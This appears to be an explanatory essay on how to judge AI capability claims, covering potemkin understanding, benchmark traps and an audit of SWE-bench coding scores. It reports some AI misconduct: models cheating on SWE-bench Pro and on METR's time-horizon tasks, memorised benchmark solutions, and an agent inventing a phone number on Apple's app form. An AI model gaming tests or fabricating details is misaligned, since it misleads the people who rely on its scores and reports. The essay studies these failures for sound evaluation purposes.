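Models that misuse a concept may have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or no stable idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they asked each model whether each item it had written was an example of the concept. The incoherence score is the share of cases in which the model's judgment conflicts with how it first presented the item, again doubled so that 1 is chance.

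The overall score was 0.22, meaning models contradicted themselves in 11 per cent of cases. GPT-4o did so in 32 per cent. Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better, and o3-mini contradicted itself in only 1 or 2 per cent of cases.

A low score shows that a model is consistent, but not that it is right. A model that writes five-eight-five haiku and accepts them all would have a perfect score. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ran similar checks on ten models up to GPT-5.2, using 491 concepts from exam questions and professional tasks, and compared the results with medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models tended to reproduce more of the mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark performance. Ten models and one field are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is a good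 reason not to choose a medical model for its consistency.

Their results show that GPT-5.2, a newer model, is also inconsistent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.86 at recognising the valid examples it had written and 0.69 at recognising the invalid ones.

### Is 0.62 really a lower bound?

The last of the original experiments is fully automatic. A model answers an exam question from MMLU. If its answer is right, it writes five related questions and answers them, and also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then grades the answers in separate queries. The researchers count a potemkin whenever the model rejects an answer that was supposed to be right or accepts one that was supposed to be wrong. Overall, about 31 per cent of the grades were not as expected, which gives a potemkin rate of 0.62 after doubling.

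Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the potemkin rate. They reason that if the model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grading was wrong, and either error shows misunderstanding. In one case, Claude worked out that the great-grandchildren of two brothers are third cousins, then marked this correct answer wrong. The method doesn't count mistakes the model fails to notice, so the true rate should be higher.

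Unnoticed mistakes do go uncounted, but the reasoning leaves out several ways the method can overcount. The simplest is that a conflict can come from a mistake in either answering or grading. Suppose a model answers 20 per cent of questions wrongly and, independently, grades 20 per cent of answers wrongly. It will reject its own answer when the answer is wrong and the grade is right (0.2 × 0.8) or when the answer is right and the grade is wrong (0.8 × 0.2). That is 32 per cent of the time, or 0.64 after doubling. The published rate for answers meant to be correct is therefore about what one would expect from a model that is wrong a fifth of the time in each role.

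Some conflicts may not involve misunderstanding. The grading prompt required the model to accept an answer only if everything in it, including the reasoning, was completely correct, so a strict grader might reject a right answer because of a careless step. The model also wrote the questions, and some may be ambiguous. One correct MMLU answer is also weak evidence of understanding, since a guess has a one-in-four chance of being right.

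According to the LessWrong post, o3-mini has almost no incoherence but a supposed lower bound of 0.66. Strict grading might explain some of that, though the post offers no explanation and the data are inconclusive. The raw 31 per cent is good evidence that these models graded their own work unreliably, but it could be above or below the true share of potemkins.

### The same approach with newer models

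The models in the original experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 32-concept test on models released in 2026. The closest follow-up, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), replaces the concepts with puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark in the same series as ARC-AGI-3. In each puzzle, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, and must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

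Besides solving the puzzle, the model had to use its rule in five ways: write a program for it, judge whether five pairs followed it, create a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Programs checked the answers, which avoided arguments about labels.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84 to 89 per cent of the 400 ordinary puzzles, and two other models solved 63 and 73 per cent. The five models passed all five extra tests on only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles.

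Part of that drop is to be expected, because a model that passed each test 85 per cent of the time, with unrelated failures, would pass all five only 44 per cent of the time. Chance also plays a part, since GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both. Models also often contradicted their own rule on puzzles where they had written a correct program for it, which is more telling. These much newer models therefore show the same gap between stating a rule and using it, although Beger and colleagues mostly ran them at low reasoning effort.

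### Correct answers without the component skills

An evaluator can also start from a correct answer and check whether the model has the skills the answer seems to require. *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (Bagdonaviciute and Vineet, 2025) did this with 2,110 short videos of an object moving towards a goal. The main question was whether the object would reach the goal. Five subtests checked whether the model could identify the moving object, the goal and any hidden or blocking object, predict the motion, and describe how things were arranged.

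Only 20.6 per cent of GPT-4o's correct answers were on videos where it had passed all five subtests. Passing the perception subtests made little difference to its accuracy on the main question, which was 56.0 per cent when it passed them all and 54.4 per cent when it failed at least one. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet conclude that models often get the right answer through shortcuts.

Guessing is a simpler explanation, because the main question had two possible answers and GPT-4o was right only about 55 per cent of the time. A model that knew the answer for a tenth of the videos and guessed on the rest would also score 55 per cent, and about four-fifths of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. So the experiment shows that a single correct answer is weak evidence of skill, but it doesn't show that a model can do well on the whole test without the skills. Another OpenAI model, o1, came closer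 to the expected pattern. It was right 60.1 per cent of the time when it passed both physics subtests and 48.6 per cent otherwise.

### Familiar formulas in the wrong conditions

This kind of check is more informative when models score highly, because guessing can't explain high scores. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 436 textbook problems that models solve by writing programs. GPT-5.5 solved 97.6 per cent of them with reasoning switched on. The researchers then made 67 "traps", each by changing one condition of a problem so that the usual method no longer worked.

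One trap depends on the word "eastward". Temperature rises by 5°C for every 100 km to the east, and the model must work out how fast an eastward wind changes the local temperature. An eastward wind blows towards the east and brings cooler air, so the answer should be negative. In 8 of 27 runs, models gave the positive answer, which would be correct for an east wind, because that blows from the east and brings warmer air.

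For each trap, Ran and colleagues worked out in advance the wrong answer that the usual method would give. A model that returns exactly that number is unlikely to have made a random slip. In one problem, two balls roll towards each other while the Earth's rotation deflects them, and the task is to find the speed at which they just miss. The usual method doesn't account for the balls being large enough to touch before they reach the midpoint. Models gave the predicted wrong speed in 18 of 27 runs.

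Some failures closely resemble the rhyme case. In one, a model correctly described a quantity in its program as an average over a layer of air, then used it as though it were the surface value.

Stronger models failed far fewer traps. On traps whose original problem the model had solved, the failure rate fell from 36 per cent for the weakest of nine configurations to 3 per cent for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning. The hardest traps pushed an approximation beyond the range where it holds, and the nine configurations together solved those only 42 per cent of the time. Ran and colleagues describe even the best models as weak at this kind of judgement, which is hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 3 per cent. But that rate may understate how often they fail, because GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the 67 traps and the researchers kept only traps that a leading model could solve.

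People make these mistakes too. A tired student might well miss the difference between "east" and "eastward". If so, the original problem was never a keystone for people either, and the traps show a gap in the exam more than a peculiarity of models. Either way, someone who trusts a model because it solved the textbook problem may use it where the textbook method fails.

### A procedure for evaluators

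An evaluator can combine the better parts of these studies:

1. State the concept and list the ways in which people and models might misunderstand it. This extends the first step of Kalaitzidis's audit, which is to state the claim about the capability.
2. Choose keystone questions that rule out each misunderstanding on the list. Include a definition, a few examples to classify and a faulty definition to correct.
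3. Write several kinds of questions that use the concept, including some where a changed condition makes the usual method fail. Keep other demands low, so that a failure is unlikely to come from awkward constraints.
4. Record the wrong answer that each misunderstanding would produce before running the test.
5. Ask each question several times in separate sessions, and have programs or independent experts grade the answers. Don't let the model grade itself.
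6. Give the same questions to people, and compare the model with those who passed the keystone questions.
7. Report the share of wrong answers without doubling it, along with the score that guessing would give.

How to interpret the model's result depends on how people do on the same questions. If the model gets 30 per cent wrong after passing the keystone, and people who pass it get only 5 per cent wrong, then passing is much weaker evidence of understanding for the model than for people. If people also get 30 per cent wrong, the keystone tests too little or the questions are too hard.

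The test also needs enough questions. Mancoridis and colleagues had only about 32 generation answers per model, so a rate of 0.40 had a standard error of about 0.09. Halving that error would take about 128 answers per model.

### When the questions become training targets

Developers can train on questions like these as easily as on any others. Mancoridis and colleagues suggest that training include ways to detect and reduce potemkins. A developer could generate matching definition, classification and editing tasks for thousands of concepts and train a model on them, which would probably lower its potemkin rate.

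The fall could mean that the model now connects its explanations with what it does, which would be a real improvement, or only that it has become familiar with the tasks. In the formal account, training discourages interpretations that give wrong answers to the practised questions, but an interpretation that is right on all of those and wrong elsewhere can remain. It now also passes the test designed to detect it.

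Rewarding self-consistency would be especially risky, because a model could raise its score by producing only obvious textbook examples, which are easy to recognise later, or by making the same mistake both times.

New questions reduce the risk of contamination. Beger and colleagues wrote programs that generate new grid pairs. They also made 50 new puzzles by hand, and models passed all five extra tests on these only 1 to 8 per cent of the time. The researchers judge the new puzzles to be somewhat harder than the old ones, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from models' familiarity with the public set.

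Practising one type of question can help a model even on new questions of that type, so evaluators should also hold back at least one type of question that uses the concept. If a model has practised defining, classifying and editing, they could test whether it can work backwards from a result, as in the grid puzzles. This works only until developers start training on that type too. Evaluators should record when each type became public, because a lower potemkin rate after that date may reflect practice.

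## A worked audit of coding ability, 2023 to 2026

Coding is a good category for trying out these checks because programs can grade most of the answers, developers have reported scores from the same family of tests since 2023, and finished software provides evidence from outside the tests. The tests are SWE-bench, a filtered version called SWE-bench Verified, and a harder successor called SWE-bench Pro.

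### What a SWE-bench task contains

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users of a project report a bug or request a feature by opening an issue. A programmer with a fix submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 2,294 that had been merged, resolved an issue, and made at least one failing test pass.

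The model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the project's code from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It must produce a patch, a file listing the changes to make. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of the project's own tests, neither of which the model can see. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the patch breaks anything else. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

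SWE-bench is much closer to a programmer's job than HumanEval's short functions, but it still covers only a small part of what people mean by coding. The human fixes changed an average of 33 lines. Nobody has to decide what to build, design a system from scratch or ask the user what they meant. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) points out that 46 per cent of the tasks in the Verified set come from one project, the web framework Django. On content alone, the benchmark supports a claim about resolving written issues in popular Python projects.

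SWE-bench was a training target from the start. Along with the test, Jimenez and colleagues published 19,000 training examples of the same kind and fine-tuned two models on them. They took these examples from 37 other projects to avoid contamination.

### The scores from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96 per cent of the tasks when a simple search program chose its input files. When the researchers instead gave it exactly the files that the human fix had changed, it solved 4.8 per cent, so some of its failures came from not having the right code.

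By August 2024, GPT-4o solved 16 per cent of the original tasks and 33.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with the same harness. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three reviewers for each. OpenAI discarded 68.3 per cent of the reviewed tasks because at least one reviewer found a serious fault, and chose the 500 Verified tasks from the rest.

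The rise from 1.96 to 33.2 per cent is therefore partly due to a change of test. GPT-4o's score doubled between the original set and the Verified set. The Verified tasks are somewhat easier, since reviewers estimated that 196 of them would take a programmer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. But OpenAI also found higher scores among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the original set contained many tasks that nobody could pass. The earlier part of the rise, from 1.96 to 16 per cent, came from a better harness as well as a better model.

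Sources disagree about how far scores on SWE-bench Verified then rose. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives a rise from 60 per cent to "near 100%" in one year, and The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) repeats the figure. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published that February, reports that the best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. Stanford may have expressed performance as a share of a human baseline, which would explain the difference. As a percentage of tasks solved, 80.9 is the safer figure for early 2026.

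### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

Progress had slowed by then, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least 82 of the problems (59.4 per cent) had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

In 49 of them, the tests were too strict about how the programmer should write the fix. One task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of programs. Its tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One description covers one bug in a mathematics function, but the tests come from a pull request that fixed three. The other seven had various faults.

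These 138 problems are not a random sample, so the 59.4 per cent fault rate among them can't be applied to the whole benchmark. Tests that reject correct fixes make models fail, so tasks with such tests are overrepresented among those that models fail. The audit establishes faults in 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4 per cent. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives Epoch AI's earlier estimate as 5 to 10 per cent.

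The audit reveals very little about the other 362 tasks. Their tests can't reject every correct fix, because o3 reliably passed them, but some may be weak enough to accept a wrong one. Studying the tasks that a model fails is a poor way to find such tests.

A faulty grader can therefore push a score in either direction. Let p be the share of tasks that a model really solves, a the chance that the grader rejects a correct fix, and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The expected score is

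p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

Suppose the grader rejects 10 per cent of correct fixes and accepts 10 per cent of wrong ones. A weak model that solves 20 per cent of the tasks will then score 26 per cent, and a strong one that solves 80 per cent will score 74. The weak model's score rises because most of its fixes are wrong and some are accepted, while the strong model's falls because most of its fixes are correct and some are rejected. Progress from the weak model to the strong one therefore looks like 48 percentage points instead of 60.

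The 82 faulty tasks also roughly limit how high a model can score honestly. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6 per cent, only a little above the best score at the time. To score near 100 per cent, a model would also have to pass most of the faulty tasks, which it is more likely to do by knowing the hidden requirements than by programming well.

### SWE-bench Pro

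OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the public set of SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. The best score on that set rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, also reports an audit of these tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts at them. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4 per cent of the public set). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent were broken and withdrew its recommendation five months after making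 it.

Other people had already found problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of the whole set by one user, who judged 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's estimate, which also counted tasks whose tests were too easy to pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models cheated on it.

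If about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that passed all the sound tasks and no broken ones would score 70 per cent. The best model scored 80.3, so at least 10 points came from tasks that OpenAI considers broken. Weak tests explain some of these passes. The engineers chose insufficient testing as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, and an incomplete fix can pass those. On other broken tasks, models may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

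Faulty tasks can't account for the whole rise. Even if models went from passing none of the faulty tasks to passing all of them, that would add only 30 of the 57 points. At least 27 points must have come from tasks in which OpenAI found no serious fault. If the engineers' higher count is right, the minimum is about 23 points. This is good evidence that models became better at passing sound tests, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from preparation.

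The engineers looked only at flagged tasks, so the audit may have missed some faults. It is also hard for outsiders to check, because OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task in either audit (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). With those verdicts, anyone could recalculate the scores without the broken tasks. The software company Morph reports that Scale AI released a corrected set of 642 tasks in September.

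### What the models had already seen

SWE-bench's projects are public, and model developers commonly train on such code, so contamination was likely from the beginning. In 2023 it seems to have had little effect. Jimenez and colleagues compared models' scores on issues from before and after the start of that year and found little difference for most models, although scores were so low that a difference would have been hard to see.

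By 2026 the signs were much clearer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible, equivalent to 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark. In one Django task, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and suggested that Django had added it around version 4.1, which the project's public release notes confirm.

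OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the Verified set, for up to 15 turns each. All three models reproduced details of some tasks that they could hardly have guessed. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini wrote out details of the issue and the exact change that fixed it.

This proves that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI published examples rather than the share of tasks affected, so there is no way to subtract the effect from a score. Some of the knowledge is also useful. A programmer who knows Django well would remember what version 4.1 added, and a model with the same knowledge will be more helpful to people who use Django, though it won't have that advantage on a company's private code.

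OpenAI does not give new contamination figures for SWE-bench Pro, but in its February tests it found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Ganhotra notes that developers knew about the risk. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it put a footnote about memorisation beside the model's Pro score, and Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks had flagged some problems.

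Comparing a model's scores on public and private tasks gives a rough idea of how much the public material helps it. Morph lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 61.5 per cent on Scale AI's public set and 51.5 per cent on its private set, which uses commercial code. The ten-point gap could be due to contamination, but it could also be due to the private tasks being harder.

### Whether training for SWE-bench improves other coding

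Removing contaminated tasks would not remove the effect of task familiarity. If practice on issues makes a model better at programming, the model should also do better at other work in the same projects. Shibaev and colleagues, most of whom work for the software company JetBrains, tested this in August 2026 with seven public models that other groups had trained to do well on SWE-bench. Each started from one of three open Qwen models with 7 or 32 billion parameters.

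The researchers built their tests from Django because so much of SWE-bench Verified comes from it. In the first test, a model had to write the body of a method (a named block of code) from a description. In the second, it had to finish a method from its first half. In the third, it had to find and repair the one damaged method in a file, using the resulting error report. The researchers graded the answers with Django's test suite. They also gave the models 341 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming puzzles.

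The table shows how each trained model's scores differ from those of the Qwen model it started from, in percentage points.

| Trained model | SWE-bench Verified | Write a method | Finish a method | Repair a method | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
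| R2EGym-32B | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |
| R2EGym-7B | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |

Every model gained at least 13 points on SWE-bench Verified, but on the other four tests, scores fell 18 times and rose only ten times. The repair scores are the most surprising, because six of the seven models got worse at fixing a damaged method in Django, a task that sounds very close to what they had practised.

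Some of the largest falls occurred because SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM sometimes ignored the required answer format, so their scores understate how well they can program. Six of the models improved slightly at writing a method, but with 359 test problems, a score near 65 per cent has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Four of those six gains are measured from the same Qwen model's score, so an unlucky result for that model would inflate all four.

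The researchers then fine-tuned two of the Qwen models on one Django task at a time. Each of the six new models improved on the task it was trained for, by 5.3 to 23.1 points. On the tests they weren't trained for, the models' scores fell in 13 comparisons and rose in five. Training the smaller model to repair methods raised its repair score from 17.8 to 41.0 per cent but hardly changed its LiveCodeBench score.

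These results are fairly strong evidence against treating a SWE-bench gain in a small model as a gain in coding generally, but weaker evidence that the training taught nothing useful beyond SWE-bench. On SWE-bench, a model works as an agent that can search the project, run code and correct its mistakes over many steps. Shibaev and colleagues deliberately gave each model a single attempt with none of these options, so their tests could not measure any skill at working in steps. Zou and colleagues' training on terminal tasks did carry over to other benchmarks, most of which required agents. Repeating the Django tests with an agent harness would show whether the difference in method explains the difference in results.

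The comparison also leaves out the largest models. Shibaev and colleagues accept that leading models have improved across a broad range of tests, which they regard as better evidence of general progress. But two models with different strengths can rank differently on different coding tests. Qwen3-32B beats Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on SWE-bench Verified by 23.0 to 7.0 per cent, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is better at completing methods, by 60.2 to 43.5. Someone who wants a tool that completes code as they type would be better served by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, despite its lower SWE-bench score.

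### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

The third check is whether a model can use the concepts it can explain. SWE-bench already requires models to use what they know, so for coding the closest equivalent is whether a patch that passes the tests is good enough for the project to use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers who make such decisions for three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

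Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score 50 per cent.

On this scale, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 points below their scores from the automatic grader, with a standard error of 2.7 points. METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for their disagreements. Many of the rejected patches worked but were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the problem at all. This second group is direct evidence that some tests are too weak, a flaw that OpenAI's audit of difficult problems was poorly suited to finding.

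METR found much less evidence that the tests are too strict. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found an acceptable patch for only one issue. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, because a test can be unfair without rejecting a good patch if the models' patches are wrong for other reasons. The sample also included only 27 issues from three projects, so the true share of issues where the tests reject an acceptable patch could be several times higher.

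A model whose patch was rejected might still have been able to write a better one. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch after hearing from the maintainers. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems, and says its results do not establish a limit on what the models can do. The study was easier on the models in one respect, because the maintainers ignored the usual requirement that a patch include its own tests.

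The maintainers' acceptance rate also rose with newer models, so the progress isn't only in the automatic score. The acceptance rate seemed to rise about 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but METR considers the evidence for this difference weak. The difference shrinks and loses statistical significance when the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time.

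### Larger projects and open-world evaluations

All these tasks are small. To test agents on larger ones, researchers have begun to use what Kapoor and colleagues call open-world evaluations. An evaluator gives an agent one or a few tasks that might take a person days or weeks, often in a setting with real users and services. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, such as a login check. The evaluator then reads the record of what the agent did instead of reducing it to a score. An open-world evaluation need not have all of these features.

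Some of the results would have been very hard to predict from a score of 2 per cent in 2023. The researcher Nicholas Carlini used Claude agents to build a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. The experiment cost about $20,000, and the compiler can compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In other projects, hundreds of agents together wrote a million-line web browser, and agents rebuilt Next.js, a popular framework for making websites.

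Kapoor and colleagues ran a smaller test in which an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Besides writing the app, the agent had to sign the software, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and see the app through review. It succeeded, with one avoidable intervention when it failed to keep track of where it had stored some login details. The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that was for development. Nearly all the rest was for repeated checks on whether Apple had finished its review.

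The evaluators also found from the record that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form. A benchmark that checked only whether the app was published would have missed this, but anyone considering letting an agent act for their company would want to know about it.

These projects are strong evidence that agents can stay on task through far more work than a SWE-bench task requires. Familiarity with short bug fixes probably wouldn't be enough for a model to produce a working compiler. But writing a compiler suits an agent unusually well, because C is thoroughly documented and a program can check whether the compiled code behaves correctly. The same agents might do much worse on software whose users can't say exactly what they want.

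A demonstration also shows that something is possible, but not how often it happens. If an agent succeeds on its only attempt, its true success rate could be 90 per cent or 20. Groups that run similar projects can't easily compare their models, because they may have given different amounts of help and the web that the agents search keeps changing. The people who ran a project are often the only ones to describe it, and they may not report their failures. Kapoor and colleagues accept most of these limits for the sake of realism. They recommend that evaluators release the agents' records, list every human intervention, and report success rates for a given budget where they can afford to.

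Speeding up existing programs provides more repeatable evidence, because researchers can time the result. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined three benchmarks in which agents make real software run faster. They first repeated the human experts' improvements on four types of machine. On one benchmark, SWE-Perf, only 11 of the 140 improvements met the benchmark's own standard every time, which means that many of its tasks do not reliably measure speed.

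On the other two benchmarks, 450 tasks remained valid. At least one of ten published agents matched or beat the human expert on 384 of them, and at least one made the program faster than it had been on all but one. This is good evidence of real engineering skill, but taking the best of ten results for each task makes performance look better than any single agent's would. The two benchmarks also rank agents differently in nine of 28 comparisons, partly because one scoring rule gives enormous weight to a few bad results.

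### Three time horizons for one model

METR defines a model's time horizon as how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated.

An evaluator can count attempts in which the model cheated as failures, leave them out, or count them as successes. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, solving three properly, failing four and cheating on three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 43 per cent if those attempts are left out (three out of seven), and 60 per cent if cheating counts as success. Only the last rule puts the rate above half, which would give the model a time horizon longer than these tasks. If cheating is common on long tasks, the choice of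 rule can greatly change the estimated time horizon.

Counting cheating as failure is the best rule for someone who wants the work done properly, and it gives the lowest figure. It may understate ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving those attempts out makes sense only if the model would have done about as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if it mostly cheats when a task is too hard. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model satisfies the grader. METR did not consider its estimates robust. Still, a headline giving only one of them would have misled readers about Sol far more than a few faulty test cases could.

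### The strongest claim each result supports

Tests, maintainers' judgments, timed programs and finished software all indicate that models have become much better at programming. These measurements have different enough faults that no single fault could explain all the results. The size of the improvement is much less certain, and none of the percentages listed here measures coding ability in general.

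| Evidence | Strongest claim about coding that it supports |
|---|---|
| 80.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | The best models could pass the tests for most written issues in 12 public Python projects, with some help from having seen the code before. |
| Rise from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro | In eight months, the best models became much better at passing tests for changes to public projects in four languages. Faulty tasks explain at most about half of the rise. |
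| Django tests by Shibaev and colleagues | For models of up to 32 billion parameters, training for SWE-bench does not reliably improve code written in a single attempt, even in a project that SWE-bench uses. |
| Maintainers' reviews for METR | Models up to late 2025 wrote some patches that maintainers would merge without changes, but only about half as many as the tests suggested. |
| Timed programs examined by Chen and colleagues | For most tasks with a reliable measurement, at least one of ten agents could speed up real software as much as a human expert had. |
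| Projects surveyed by Kapoor and colleagues | With enough money and occasional help, agents can complete some software projects that would take people weeks. |
| METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol | With cheating counted as failure, the model completes about half of METR's tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours. |
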